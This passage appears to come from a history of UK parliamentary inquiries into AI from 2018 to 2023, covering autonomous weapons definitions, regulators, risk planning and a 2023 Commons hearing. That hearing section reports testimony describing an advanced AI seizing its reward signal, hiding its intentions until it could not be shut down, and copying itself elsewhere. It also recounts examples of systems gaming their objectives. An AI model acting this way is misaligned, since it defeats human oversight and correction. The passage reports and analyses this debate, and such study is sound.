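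In the reply, UK Research and Innovation, the new public body for research funding, said that it agreed with the recommendation. It said that it already assessed ethical issues when experts reviewed applications, and that these "existing processes" would take account of concerns about AI, although the committee had said that "additional measures" were required. In a separate conclusion, the committee had proposed that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and the Alan Turing Institute advise researchers on how others might misuse their work. Ministers responded by referring readers to the last section of their response, a general statement about the centre that does not mention misuse.

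### Britain's definition of an autonomous weapon

The committee's sharpest criticism of the government concerned how the Ministry of Defence distinguished "automated" from "autonomous" systems in its September 2017 guidance on unmanned aircraft. Under the guidance, an automated system follows predefined rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. An autonomous system "is capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and can choose a course of action without depending on human oversight.

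Alvin Wilby of the defence company Thales told the committee about the Israeli Harpy drone, which armed forces had already used in combat. He said it could loiter over an area and decide which target to go for. The table compares the British definition with several that Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, sent to the committee, and applies each to the Harpy as Wilby described it.

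| State | What makes a weapon autonomous | Would the Harpy count? |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | It understands higher-level intent and direction, and can decide on a course of action | No |
| United States | Once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator | Yes |
| Norway | It searches for, identifies and attacks targets without an operator intervening | Yes |
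| Netherlands | It selects and attacks targets that match set characteristics, and nobody can stop the attack after launch | Yes, if nobody can call it off |
| France | It has no human supervision at all, and no link to the chain of command | Only if it has no such link |
| Italy | It decides from its own learning and rules, adapts independently of its programming, and is entirely beyond human control | Probably not |

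The American wording requires only that nobody approves the target after launch, while the British wording also requires the drone to understand what its commander is trying to achieve. Such a machine, if ordered to stop an enemy crossing a river, might work out for itself whether to destroy the bridge, block the road or jam the enemy's radios. The committee thought that the British definition could imply "at least some level of sentience". Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 had given evidence to MPs in 2016. The group's *Lords AI committee* placed the definition "in the realm of science fiction".

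The definition mattered because the ministry had said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. It added that such systems did not exist and were unlikely to for many years, "if at all". Under its definition, the ministry was promising not to build something it thought might never exist, and it remained free to buy a weapon like the Harpy. The committee feared that Britain might drift into using more and more autonomous weapons without ever deciding to. It also thought the definition weakened Britain's influence at the United Nations, where governments were discussing limits on such weapons and 22 countries supported a ban. The British government opposed a ban because it considered existing international law adequate.

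The ministry's distinction made some sense. Major Kitty McKendrick, a visiting fellow at the think tank Chatham House, said she would not call a weapon genuinely autonomous if it looked for certain features and attacked whatever had them, because it was following a predictable program. Commanders need to know which of their weapons are predictable. Sharkey himself objected to treating the Harpy as an example of AI, because he thought it was a fairly simple system. But a weapon that follows fixed rules can still kill the wrong people in a situation its rules do not cover, and a definition based on understanding does not address that.

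Most witnesses thought the central question was how much control people kept, but human control could mean very different things. According to Sharkey, a person operating the American Patriot missile system has only a brief period to veto the machine's decision. The faster such decisions are made, the less control that person has. This is a small, existing example of what the House of Lords Library would later call passive loss of control.

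The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence asked the government to assemble a panel of military and AI experts and, within eight months, to bring the UK's definition of autonomous weapons into line with "the rest of the world". The call for alignment was the weakest part of its case, because other countries did not share a single definition. France and Italy defined such weapons much more narrowly than the United States did, while Austria's definition was so broad that it might include a weapon needing somewhat less human control than traditional arms. But the committee was right that, of the definitions it had seen, only Britain's depended on what the machine could understand.

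Matt Hancock, the digital minister, had discussed the definition with the committee in December 2017, and members came away encouraged that he might consider changing it. The government replied in June 2018 that the Ministry of Defence had "no plans to change the definition". It noted that the United Nations group had not agreed on one, and said Britain would keep taking part in the group's meetings.

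The dispute was still unresolved in April 2024, when peers debated a later Lords committee's report on AI in weapons. Computer Weekly's *Lords split over UK government approach to autonomous weapons* reported that peers complained the government would not adopt any working definition. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024), Lord Browne asked how anyone could make policy on these weapons "if we cannot find even provisional words with which to define it".

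### No new regulator, but several new bodies

Some of the committee's witnesses thought existing law could deal with AI, some wanted new rules at once, and others preferred to go slowly. The members noticed that few witnesses could say what a new rule should contain. Jerry Fishenden, a specialist in digital government, objected that if the law covered only "AI" software, some companies would stop calling their products AI. The committee's own definition was loose enough to make this easy. On the other side, the law firm Bristows pointed to aviation, where strict regulation had made people more willing to trust something dangerous.

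The committee advised against general AI rules "at this stage" and against a new regulator, and ministers accepted this conclusion more readily than any other. They set up a working group of ministers to "scan the horizon" for places where regulation should adapt. Huw Price had used the same image in 2016, when he asked for a permanent body to watch the long-term future of AI, but the ministers' group was to look for ways regulation could support new technologies. The government also provided £10 million to help regulators experiment. The committee had wanted the National Audit Office to advise on whether regulators could afford the extra work, but ministers did not take this up in their reply. Six years later Holmes, one of the committee's thirteen members, told the Lords in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report* that "it is time to legislate".

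The government had announced its new AI bodies before the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence reported, so the committee could only comment on the plans. The AI Council would bring together industry and academia to promote the technology. The Office for AI, a joint unit of two departments, would manage policy, and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation would advise on the ethics of data and AI. Hancock told the committee that the centre would not be a regulator, but he compared it to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, a regulator that grew out of Mary Warnock's inquiry. The committee warned ministers not to create a regulator inadvertently. FHI, CSER and their partners had wanted a Warnock-style commission to consider the future of AI. By 2018 ministers were using the same precedent to describe the centre, whose tasks included promoting the benefits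 of the technology and helping companies to share data.

The committee was more worried about confusion among the public bodies working on AI than about gaps in their coverage. It asked the Office for AI to coordinate the other bodies, write a national policy framework, and report to Parliament every year. The constitutional scholar Andrew Blick had suggested a stronger measure, a permanent parliamentary committee to oversee AI, modelled on the one that examines public spending. The members were sympathetic but declined to recommend it. Ministers did not promise the annual report, and said that the existing arrangements for the industrial strategy were enough for the time being.

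The government also used the new centre as a reason to postpone some of its answers. Nine of the 74 items concerned the centre, including those on the ethical code, research misuse and guidance on intelligible systems. The government acknowledged that it had answered these "in part or omitted" them, and gave a joint reply instead. It said that it was still setting up the centre and would consult on its role, and that the committee's ideas would be an "invaluable contribution".

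Ministers did not directly answer the proposal for a global summit in London by the end of 2019. They instead described their new institutions and a package worth up to £950 million for the AI industry.

### The Lords debate of November 2018

Peers debated the report on 19 November 2018, on a motion to "take note" of it, which allows discussion but does not commit the government to anything. Several committee members spoke. Lord Hollick concentrated on productivity, work and the distribution of income, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018), a copy of the official record. He stressed the word "possible" whenever he mentioned AI's impact, because few organisations had adopted the technology yet. The committee had made detailed recommendations about retraining despite this uncertainty. The Bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft, described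 his time on the committee as "an education". His main demand was for vigorous public debate, according to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford calls for vigorous public debate* (2018).

Lord Henley, a business minister, replied for the government. He had told the committee the previous winter that where nobody really knew what would happen, it was best to "let a thousand things bloom", so that a nimble government could respond afterwards. This approach is reasonable for industrial policy, where ministers can drop whatever fails, but it would be a poor way to deal with an irreversible mistake.

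Martin Rees of CSER, who had worked for years on the risks that the committee set aside, called the report "timely and balanced", according to Parallel Parliament, and described machine learning as a "potentially stupendous" breakthrough. He also told the House that AI was "still at the baby stage". If he was right, researchers' limited progress so far was a weak reason for the committee to leave out general AI.

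## The 2020 follow-up report and the government's answer

After the Lords AI committee reported in 2018 and dissolved, no committee of the House was responsible for checking what ministers did about its recommendations. On 27 February 2020, Lord McFall, the chair of the Liaison Committee, wrote to ask the science minister what the government had done about them. The minister replied on 16 September, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Committee*, a list of the inquiry's papers. The Liaison Committee had previously followed up inquiries by letter, according to the law firm CMS. This time it also held a hearing, four weeks after the minister replied, and published a report on 18 December.

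### One morning of evidence

The hearing took place over Zoom on 14 October 2020, in three panels of about 45 minutes, each with three witnesses. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Decisions Document* (2020) lists a theme for each panel. Wendy Hall, Michael Wooldridge and the Oxford economist Daniel Susskind discussed the present and predicted impact of AI. The second panel covered ethics and regulation, with Simon McDougall, the deputy information commissioner; Carly Kind of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the ethics of data and AI; and Roger Taylor, who chaired the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Two ministers, Amanda Solloway and Caroline Dinenage, and an official, Lorna Gratton, then discussed government policy.

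The Liaison Committee invited back Hall and Wooldridge, but not Nick Bostrom, who had sat with them on the Lords committee's first panel in 2017. Nobody from FHI, CSER, the Leverhulme Centre or DeepMind appeared, and the committee seems to have taken no written submissions, through which the risk researchers had contributed to both earlier inquiries. The follow-up was meant to check progress on the 2018 recommendations, which is enough to explain the choice of witnesses. The committee may also have thought that extreme risks belonged in the separate inquiry on risk planning that it had recommended that July, as reported in Wired-Gov's *Two special inquiry committees recommended to the House*. Both Cambridge centres later gave evidence to the resulting House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning.

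The people conducting the follow-up were also close to its subject. Lord Clement-Jones and four other former members of the AI committee joined the hearing, and McFall said they would draft the report for the Liaison Committee to agree. Two of the four, the Bishop of Oxford and Baroness Rock, sat on the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, whose chair was a witness. Hall sat on the government's AI Council and chaired the Ada Lovelace Institute, whose director was also a witness. They were open about these roles and knew the new AI bodies well enough to see where their work overlapped, but they were probably less well placed to notice a subject that all of the bodies had left out.

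### General AI at the hearing

Clement-Jones began with what he described as a question from three years earlier, about the biggest opportunities and risks of AI. In 2017 he had asked about the coming decade, but according to the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2020), he now asked about "the coming five years". Hall thought the biggest risk was that Britain would lose impetus. Wooldridge named the abuse of personal data and people's complacency about unreliable systems. Susskind worried about the discretion over data that governments and technology companies had gained during the pandemic.

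Wooldridge was an obvious person to ask about general AI, because his written evidence was the only source the Lords committee had cited in 2018 for its view that there had been little progress towards general AI. He now described his 2017 predictions as "still being my predictions". No one asked whether this included his view of general AI.

There was good reason to ask, because in mid-2020 the American company OpenAI had released GPT-3, a program trained to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. It could translate, answer questions, write essays and produce simple computer code, often after seeing only a few examples of what the user wanted and without separate training for each task. Five weeks before the hearing, *The Guardian* had published an opinion article written by GPT-3 and edited by the newspaper's staff. The program made many mistakes, and researchers disagreed about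 whether it was a step towards general AI. But the 2018 report had relied on the distinction between narrow and general AI, and GPT-3 did not fit easily into the narrow category. No witness or member at the hearing mentioned GPT-3 or any other language model.

No one mentioned AGI, superintelligence, existential risk or extinction in the three sessions. Speakers used "control" to refer to control of the virus, data, spending or organisations' procedures, and "safe" to describe data and Britain as a place to do business. The report's 17 conclusions and recommendations do not mention general AI or a threat to humanity's survival either, and they use "safe" only to describe the sharing and use of data.

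Some of the evidence addressed how to check a system that learns, a problem that had troubled witnesses in 2016. Taylor told the House of Lords Liaison Committee that an organisation should not assume a system was "good to go" because it had passed a test. McDougall pointed out that many algorithms keep changing after launch, so the checks must continue too. Kind wanted a "circuit breaker" to establish that a technology was ready before anyone used it on the public. Her examples were driverless cars, facial recognition and healthcare, but the same check could stop the release of a far more capable system. It would not help if the system became dangerous during development, and Kind wanted research and development to continue unimpeded.

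McDougall also doubted that the most advanced questions would be the most important. Most of the security breaches his office dealt with came from basic errors, such as failing to update a server, and he thought some of the worst situations with AI might have similar causes. This was useful advice for a regulator of existing systems, but a record of ordinary breaches cannot show much about the chance of a kind of accident that has never happened.

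### What "complacency" referred to

"Complacency" in the report's title refers mainly to the government's. The committee praised ministers in paragraph 71 for creating a range of bodies to advise on AI, but in paragraph 72 it cautioned "against complacency" and asked for better coordination, starting at the top. Clement-Jones repeated this in the House of Lords announcement, *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020). In paragraph 45, the committee also warned that complacency could leave people unprepared for changes in the job market.

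Wooldridge had meant something else by it. He described a system, tested in Durham, for judging whether the police should keep someone in custody overnight. If such a system seems to make the right decisions, he said, people start to rely on it and assume it must be better than human judgment. AAAI and UKCRC had described this danger to MPs in 2016 as AI being "too dumb rather than too smart".

### Public trust, data and ethics

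The UK Government replied on 22 February 2021 with its *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, signed by Dinenage and Solloway. They wrote that they took the message about complacency seriously, and they answered the recommendations in groups.

In 2018 ministers had promised to consider how to represent the people whose information went into data trusts. By late 2020 the Open Data Institute had run pilots, but researchers were still working on a legal framework that others could reuse. Ministers had also asked the AI Council to consider how companies should tell consumers about AI decisions. They had announced the council in 2017 but did not name its members until May 2019, and according to CMS the committee could not see why this had taken so long.

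Meanwhile, AI was increasingly being used both by and on the public. Stevens & Bolton's *House of Lords liaison committee report on AI published*, another law firm's summary, notes that the committee cited facial recognition by some police forces and projects set up in response to Covid-19. The committee also quoted a 2020 government survey in which 28% of people felt positive about AI, 20% felt negative, 44% felt neither and 8% did not know. It concluded that the government could no longer expect people to learn passively how others used their data, that ministers had to explain this actively, and that data trusts had to "pick up pace".

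Ministers agreed that trust was important and listed work already under way, including a £2.6 million project on sharing data to detect online harms. In May 2022 Clement-Jones told the Lords that there had still been "too little recent progress on data trusts" (Hansard, 2022).

The government had not committed to the ethical code that the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence asked for in 2018. Companies and other organisations had since written their own, and Kind told the hearing that about 100 sets of ethical guidelines had appeared since 2017. The Liaison Committee thought these self-written codes would be inconsistent and hard to enforce, so it asked the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to publish national standards, with one framework for developing AI and another for using it.

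Ministers replied that they were still considering the centre's functions. They had in mind monitoring AI, working with partners and testing possible interventions, but not setting standards. They had postponed several answers in 2018 because they were still setting up the centre, and they postponed this one because they were reviewing the centre, which had by then existed for more than two years. They promised to explore ways of being more open about how public bodies use algorithms to help make decisions, and by May 2022 the government had produced a transparency standard for this.

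### Jobs and retraining

Susskind thought the pandemic had increased the threat of automation. He told the committee that in the United States about 88% of the loss of middle-skilled jobs had occurred within a year of a recession, and that employers now had another reason to automate, because machines do not fall ill or have to isolate. Hall was less pessimistic. She said that some companies were "not even digital, let alone using AI", and that many would not have the money to invest. But she thought the country was "nowhere near ready" in skills.

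Wooldridge recalled that in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers behind deep learning, had said hospitals might as well stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read X-rays better. Wooldridge guessed that no radiologist had lost a job to AI since then. Hinton had underestimated how much of the job is other work, such as dealing with patients. Wooldridge did expect AI to replace people whose jobs consist of simple decisions on a form, and was "not at all optimistic" about call centres over the next 10 to 20 years.

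The committee concluded that there was "no clear sense" of AI's effect on jobs, but that change was certain. In 2018 it had wanted the government to invest in retraining. It now asked the AI Council to identify the industries most at risk, and asked for a specific scheme to train people to work alongside AI.

The government was more confident about the numbers. Ministers cited an official estimate that around 7.5% of jobs could be at high risk of automation, and a World Economic Forum forecast that AI and robotics would displace 75 million jobs worldwide between 2018 and 2022 but create 133 million. They listed many programmes, most of them not specific to AI, including free college courses, a £2.5 billion skills fund and digital "boot camps". They also mentioned AI apprenticeships and university places for people who wanted to work in AI. They did not say whether the council would identify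 the industries at risk.

### Regulators and coordination

In 2018 the Lords committee advised against general rules for AI and asked the Office for AI and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to look for gaps in existing law. The centre began this work in June 2020 with its "AI Barometer", a study of opportunities and risks in five sectors. Witnesses at the follow-up named some gaps. Kind said the Court of Appeal had recently found the legal framework for facial recognition insufficient, and she and Taylor both thought the law had not kept up with social media.

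The committee nevertheless concluded that cross-cutting regulation "cannot currently" deal with the challenges of AI, and that each sector's regulator was better placed to find the gaps. CMS remarked that the basis for this conclusion was not entirely clear. The committee recognised that regulators would need help, and asked the Information Commissioner's Office to provide a training course for them by July 2021 and the Office for AI to monitor how many took it up.

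Ministers passed this to a working group of 32 regulators and other organisations, which would form a smaller group to consider what training they needed. Ministers wrote that the work "may result" in a course, and did not accept the deadline.

The largest request concerned coordination. In 2018 the government had declined to promise an annual report on AI policy because it thought existing arrangements were enough. At the hearing, Solloway told the House of Lords Liaison Committee that she had asked for a grid of departmental responsibilities because she "was not quite sure where everything sat". Dinenage thought the arrangement looked complicated but saw this as a strength. She argued that other departments might lose interest if one minister were responsible for AI. Clement-Jones called this the most sophisticated argument against a single AI minister that he had heard.

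The committee was evidently not convinced that the arrangements were adequate. It asked for a Cabinet committee to set the direction of AI policy, starting with a five-year strategy. It also asked the government to appoint a Chief Data Officer immediately. In 2017 the government had made it a priority to fill that post by 2020, but it had not begun recruiting.

In their reply, ministers defended the division of responsibility and said they were considering the AI Council's recent proposal for a national strategy. They also announced the heads of a new Central Digital and Data Office and of the Government Digital Service, but did not say any of them would be Chief Data Officer. The government later published a national AI strategy but did not set up the Cabinet committee.

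A Cabinet committee might also have mattered for long-term risk, since it could have passed a warning from researchers to senior ministers in several departments at once. The Liaison Committee asked for the strategy to review whether existing bodies and their remits were sufficient and to prepare society to benefit from AI, but it did not ask anyone to monitor progress towards general AI.

### Autonomous weapons and research talent

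The clearest change since 2018 was in the definition of an autonomous system. In 2018 the Ministry of Defence had refused to give up a definition that required a machine to understand "higher-level intent and direction". In November 2020, after the hearing, the prime minister announced a new Autonomy Development Centre for military AI. The committee wanted the centre's first priority to be a definition of autonomous weapons that matched the ones Britain's partners used.

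Ministers replied that Britain had accepted NATO's definition, under which an autonomous system decides and acts to achieve its goals within set parameters, following an "optimal but potentially unpredictable course of action". The machine no longer had to understand what its commander intended. But this definition covers autonomous systems in general, and the ministry now had "no operative definition" of autonomous weapons. Ministers argued that there was no agreed international standard for Britain to match. The government had dropped the wording the committee disliked, possibly at the committee's urging, but had not adopted the definition it had asked for.

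The last two recommendations were about keeping Britain attractive to researchers. In response, ministers cited a survey by FHI, which their reply mentions nowhere else. Of the leading AI researchers surveyed, 35% named the UK as a likely destination for work within three years, compared with 58% for the United States.

The follow-up's 17 conclusions and recommendations also leave out two of the 2018 recommendations closest to the risk researchers' concerns. One was that funders should ask applicants how others might misuse their work, and the other was to hold a global summit in London by the end of 2019.

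### The Lords debate of May 2022

Peers debated the report on 25 May 2022, seventeen months after the committee published it. Clement-Jones opened by mentioning Gato, a new DeepMind system he described as "multipurpose AI which can do 604 functions". He said it was relevant to the debate but did not return to it, and then discussed data, ethics, coordination, skills, Britain's standing and weapons.

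Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, raised artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a speech mostly about autonomous weapons, which he wanted an international treaty to restrict. He said that existing laws of war could not cope with these weapons, and that "once we make the development from AI to AGI" the weapons might develop faster than people could physically keep up with. The Bishop of Oxford also wanted a treaty, but said that even the best AI came "nowhere near the complexity and wonder of the human mind".

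## How Parliament returned to the question, 2021–2026

On 15 October 2020, the day after the Liaison Committee's hearing on AI, the House of Lords appointed a committee on risk assessment and risk planning. Covid-19 had shown how badly the country had prepared for a pandemic. In 2017 the government's risk register had projected that a new infectious disease might kill up to 100 people. The new committee was to consider how the country prepared for other disasters, which probably gave researchers who studied catastrophes that had never happened their best opportunity yet to address Parliament.

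They also had allies among the committee's twelve members. Martin Rees had co-founded CSER, Lord Browne was a visiting researcher there, and Lord Clement-Jones had chaired the Lords AI committee.

### Extreme risks after Covid-19

In 2016 Owen Cotton-Barratt told MPs when human-level AI might arrive, but not how likely it was to end in catastrophe. In *Three lines of defence*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, later put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in six, using estimates from his book *The Precipice*. AI accounted for more than half of that risk.

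| Cause of an existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate of the chance within 100 years |
|---|---|
| AI that is not aligned with human interests | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars together | 1 in 10,000 |
| All causes | 1 in 6 |

Ord called these rough personal estimates and said other experts would differ. Nobody can test them, and a sceptic could fairly object that a table makes guesses look like measurements. But there would be a case for preparing even if the estimates were far too high. If the figure for AI were a hundred times too high, AI would still be as great an existential risk as nuclear war is by Ord's estimate.

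Unlike most earlier evidence on the subject, Ord's came with job descriptions and prices. He proposed a structure that large companies use to manage risk. Eight small units inside government departments would each look after particular dangers, a Deputy National Security Adviser would answer for all of them, and an independent institute would audit the results. The AI unit would have three civil servants and cost about £260,000 a year, out of £8.26 million for the whole scheme. On AI he also recommended:

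- free or subsidised computing power for researchers working on safety and alignment, because universities could not afford what companies were using;
- a body with six specialists to track progress in AI and its effects, at £570,000 a year;
- a commitment by the Ministry of Defence to keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons.

The second of these would have filled a gap from 2018, when the Lords AI committee set general AI aside for lack of progress and did not ask anyone to report if that changed.

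In CSER's submission, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues pointed out that humanity could not recover from an existential catastrophe, so any response had to come before it. They urged Britain to seek early international agreements on military AI, especially where it involved nuclear forces, and to help set norms for governing AI while a "window of opportunity" remained.

At a hearing on technology in January 2021, Stephen Cave of the Leverhulme Centre told the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning (2021) that AI was not a single risk that officials could list next to flooding. He said a committee considering steam engines 200 years earlier might have worried about explosions and missed the industrialisation of warfare and the growth of cities. Cave thought officials should start from the outcomes they wanted to avoid, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure,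 and ask how AI might make each more likely. His examples did not include loss of control, though it could have gone on such a list.

John Thornhill of the *Financial Times* had been experimenting with GPT-3 and called it "quite phenomenal". Nobody had mentioned GPT-3 at the Liaison Committee's hearing three months earlier. Thornhill was worried about disinformation. On existential risk, he said only that experts disagreed widely, with Stuart Russell at one end and the roboticist Rodney Brooks at the other.

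Simon Beard of CSER reminded the members that they had invited an existential risk expert, then spoke mostly about food supplies, climate change, cyber security and forecasting. He said that the best forecasters could see about 12 months ahead, and that beyond that there was no real evidence of anyone doing better than anyone else. This is a reason to distrust both Ord's odds for the coming century and Nick Jennings's assurance to MPs in 2016 that out-of-control machines would not be a problem in the lifetime of anyone in the room. Rees asked whether AI would make cyberattacks worse.

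*Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), by the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, lists AI first among the case studies on which the committee took evidence. The report has separate boxes on climate change, solar storms, biological security, an Icelandic volcano and a reservoir in Derbyshire, but none on AI. Its conclusions on resilience and risk assessment include a call to renew the biological security strategy, but nothing specific to AI.

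The committee adopted ideas that could have helped with AI indirectly. It wanted an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience, led by a Government Chief Risk Officer, which resembled parts of Ord's scheme. It also criticised the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's classified list of dangers, for looking only two years ahead. Sir Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, had told members that "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." The committee recommended looking five years ahead, with an additional 15-year assessment for the most significant risks and for those that were unlikely, slow or impossible to date. A 15-year assessment made in 2021 would reach only 2036, before the decade for which the average expert cited by Cotton-Barratt had predicted even odds of human-level AI.

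They were also unhappy with how the Treasury counts future benefits. Its guidance reduces a benefit's value for every year people must wait for it. At the standard rate of 3.5% a year, preventing £100 million of damage in 30 years' time is worth about £36 million today. Ord had asked for a change to this rule, as had several witnesses with no connection to FHI.

The government plotted each risk by its impact and likelihood. The committee thought this might be misleading because officials could not accurately quantify the likelihood of many risks, so it suggested plotting impact against vulnerability as well. This was the most useful proposal for AI, because ministers could then have asked how well the country would cope with an AI system that nobody controlled without first settling whether Ord's one-in-ten estimate was right.

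The committee's main answer to unpredictable dangers was "generalised resilience", the ability to absorb and recover from almost any kind of shock. This suits floods and power cuts, which have similar consequences whatever causes them. It cannot deal with a catastrophe that leaves nobody to recover, as Avin and colleagues had in effect told the members. The committee's definition of an extreme risk helps to explain the choice. It covered events that would cause widespread damage and "compromise the achievement of the strategic objectives set by the Government", which would include a bad winter of power cuts as well as human extinction.

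Peers debated the report on 12 January 2023, more than a year after its publication. According to Hansard's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023), Rees told them that "we are still in denial about a whole raft of newly emergent mega-threats".

### The Commons hearing of January 2023

Thirteen days later, on 25 January 2023, the Commons Science and Technology Committee held the first hearing of a new inquiry into how to govern AI, and MPs heard explicitly that AI might kill everyone. The chair was now Greg Clark, who as science minister in 2015 had approved the robotics council that was never set up. Graham Stringer and Carol Monaghan had both sat on the committee during its 2016 inquiry, and Michael Osborne, one of the witnesses, had given evidence to that inquiry about jobs. He appeared with Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford who specialised in the dangers of very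 advanced AI.

Eight weeks earlier, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could answer questions and write essays. Clark had asked it for three questions that a select committee might ask about regulating AI. According to the transcript, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), its questions bore an "uncanny resemblance" to the committee's own, and the committee's clerks thought it highly likely that ChatGPT had copied their terms of reference.

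Stringer, who had asked the "Terminator" question in 2016, now asked Osborne where AI was going and "whether we should be frightened of it or not". Osborne would not predict much beyond rapid change. He gave a better answer a few minutes later, when the Labour MP Dawn Butler asked about bias. He said unbiased data would not be enough, because AI pursues "the goals that we say, not the goals that we want".

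He illustrated this with the story of a dog in Paris in 1908 that was given a piece of steak for pulling a drowning child from the Seine. Soon it was rescuing children every other day, and an investigation found that it was pushing them in. The dog had no malice and was doing what people rewarded rather than what they wanted. The story would have been as useful to Stringer in 2016 as any answer he received.

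#### Cohen's argument

Tracey Crouch, a Conservative, asked Cohen what risks AI posed. He told her that superhuman AI, by which he meant a system better than people at almost any task, carried a different class of risk, "which is that it could kill everyone".

He also began with a dog, which its owner can train with treats as long as the owner controls them. If the dog finds the cupboard where they are kept, it no longer needs to obey. A bear in the woods would probably just take the bag of treats. Developers train some AI in a similar way, using a signal that works like a reward. A weak system can earn the signal only by doing what they want, but a system strong enough to seize control of the signal would get more of it that way, so its behaviour might suddenly change. It would then have a reason to keep people from interfering and to put as much energy as possible into protecting its position,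 which "would leave us without any energy for ourselves".

The argument assumes a machine that aims for the signal itself and plans far ahead to secure it. It is debatable whether training would produce such a machine, and Cohen did not claim that all AI worked this way. A program that only made predictions, or only imitated people, would not have the same reason to take over. He wanted regulation to target "long-term-planning artificial agents using a learned model of the world" and leave most other AI alone. This also answered Crouch's worry that nobody could regulate AI without an agreed definition, since a law could describe the dangerous design without using the term "AI". Companies would also find it harder to escape such a law by calling their products something else, a risk the Lords AI committee had heard about in 2018.

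Stephen Metcalfe, who had chaired the committee after its 2016 report and now co-chaired the all-party group on AI, was not persuaded. He saw nothing intelligent in the technology, likened Cohen's account to the plot of "Terminator" and asked whether people could not "just pull the plug". Cohen agreed that they could with the systems of the day. But he said a machine much cleverer than people would presumably avoid raising suspicion while people could still shut it down, and might first copy itself to a computer nobody knew about. Metcalfe called this "an unrealistic scenario" and asked about repeatability, meaning whether a system reliably gives the result its makers want. Cohen replied that running a system through a set of tests would not help much against a true catastrophe.

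He had told Metcalfe much the same thing Nick Bostrom had been writing for years about the off switch. A committee had finally heard both the objection and the reply, though the exchange lasted only about a minute.

#### How realistic the danger was

Aaron Bell, another Conservative, compared the worry to fears that the particle accelerator at CERN, the European physics laboratory, might accidentally end the universe. Bell asked whether Cohen could realistically see a problem within 30 years, and Cohen said yes. Cohen said both fears might seem reasonable at first glance, but the fear about CERN went away when academics looked closely, while the fear about AI did not. This was an accurate description of the researchers who shared his view, but others had looked closely at AI and stopped worrying, and the members would have learned more if one of them had been on the panel.

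Bell also doubted that every country would obey a global rule. Cohen asked him to imagine a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that would actually kill everyone. If all countries understood what it did, none would race to reach it. The comparison leaves out most of the difficulty. Companies earn money from each slightly more capable AI system they build, and nobody can be sure which one will be dangerous. Osborne had just told the committee that Google was willing to take more risk in releasing AI because of competition from OpenAI.

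When Bell asked him the same question, Osborne replied that "the bleak scenario is realistic". He said that intelligence had allowed humans to change the face of the earth, and that a technology that captured it might be as dangerous to people as people had been to the dodo. He saw "a massive AI arms race" between America and China and among technology companies, and wanted governments to stop it and "play for as much time as we can". He took some hope from the control of nuclear weapons, which also give an advantage to whoever uses them successfully.

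Neither witness would give a date. Osborne felt confident predicting about five years ahead, and expected AI to take over routine work in that time but not leadership or negotiation. Cohen saw a small chance of superhuman AI within five years and some chance that it would take more than 60. He reminded the members that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Osborne cited Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists as an example of an expert expecting progress too soon.

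Katherine Fletcher, a biologist by training, suggested near the end that AI might be safer if it had to worry about its supply of electricity, as animals worry about food. Cohen said that a sufficiently advanced system would start to worry about this anyway, because a power failure would stop it from achieving its goals. Stuart Russell uses the same reasoning in his coffee robot example, and it suggests that Fletcher's remedy could make a machine harder to switch off. Cohen told her that he was less confident that anyone could write the rule she had in mind, and Clark moved on, as the session had overrun.

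The second panel was about business and health. Fletcher said that, despite "some of the apocalyptic things", the country had to embrace the opportunity. Monaghan asked Manish Patel, who ran a medical AI firm, about the risks in healthcare. Patel described a program that seemed excellent at finding breast cancer in scans, but its developers found that it was relying on a corner of the image where the result was already printed. Nobody connected this with the dog in the Seine, although the fault was the same and the product might have been sold to a hospital.

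### What had changed since Osborne's first appearance

In June 2016, at a hearing of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, Tania Mathias had asked Osborne how anyone could verify that a system which learns was still working as intended. She called this "the Hollywood question". Osborne disagreed, calling it "a critical question for the field". Mathias also asked whether people could build intelligence aligned with human values, and Osborne replied that the difficulty was knowing what human values were. She said, "You cannot have Tibetan AI", and the chair then ended the panel.

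| Subject | Osborne in June 2016 | Osborne in January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| General AI | "a very distant prospect" | Possible this century, and probably far more capable than people, though not imminent |
| Recent progress | Mostly existing methods applied to narrow tasks with more data | Language models had far exceeded expectations, but still had serious gaps in reasoning |
| Human goals | Hard to imagine an algorithm that understood everything a person wanted | AI would pursue whatever goal people set, even if they had meant something else |
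| Fixing its faults | Full verification was not possible yet, but "We can get there" | "we have no idea how to address most of them" |
| Main danger discussed | Low pay and inequality as machines took over jobs | Bias, disruption, arms races and possibly the end of human life |

He had not simply reversed his opinion, since "very distant" and "this century" are compatible, and in 2023 he still described AI as very far from human intelligence. He said ChatGPT could not work out how to join two sheets of paper with scissors and a sticking plaster. He had also worried about verification from the start. In 2016 he called himself a critic of deep learning, the technique behind the language models that later surprised him, because it made systems hard to check.

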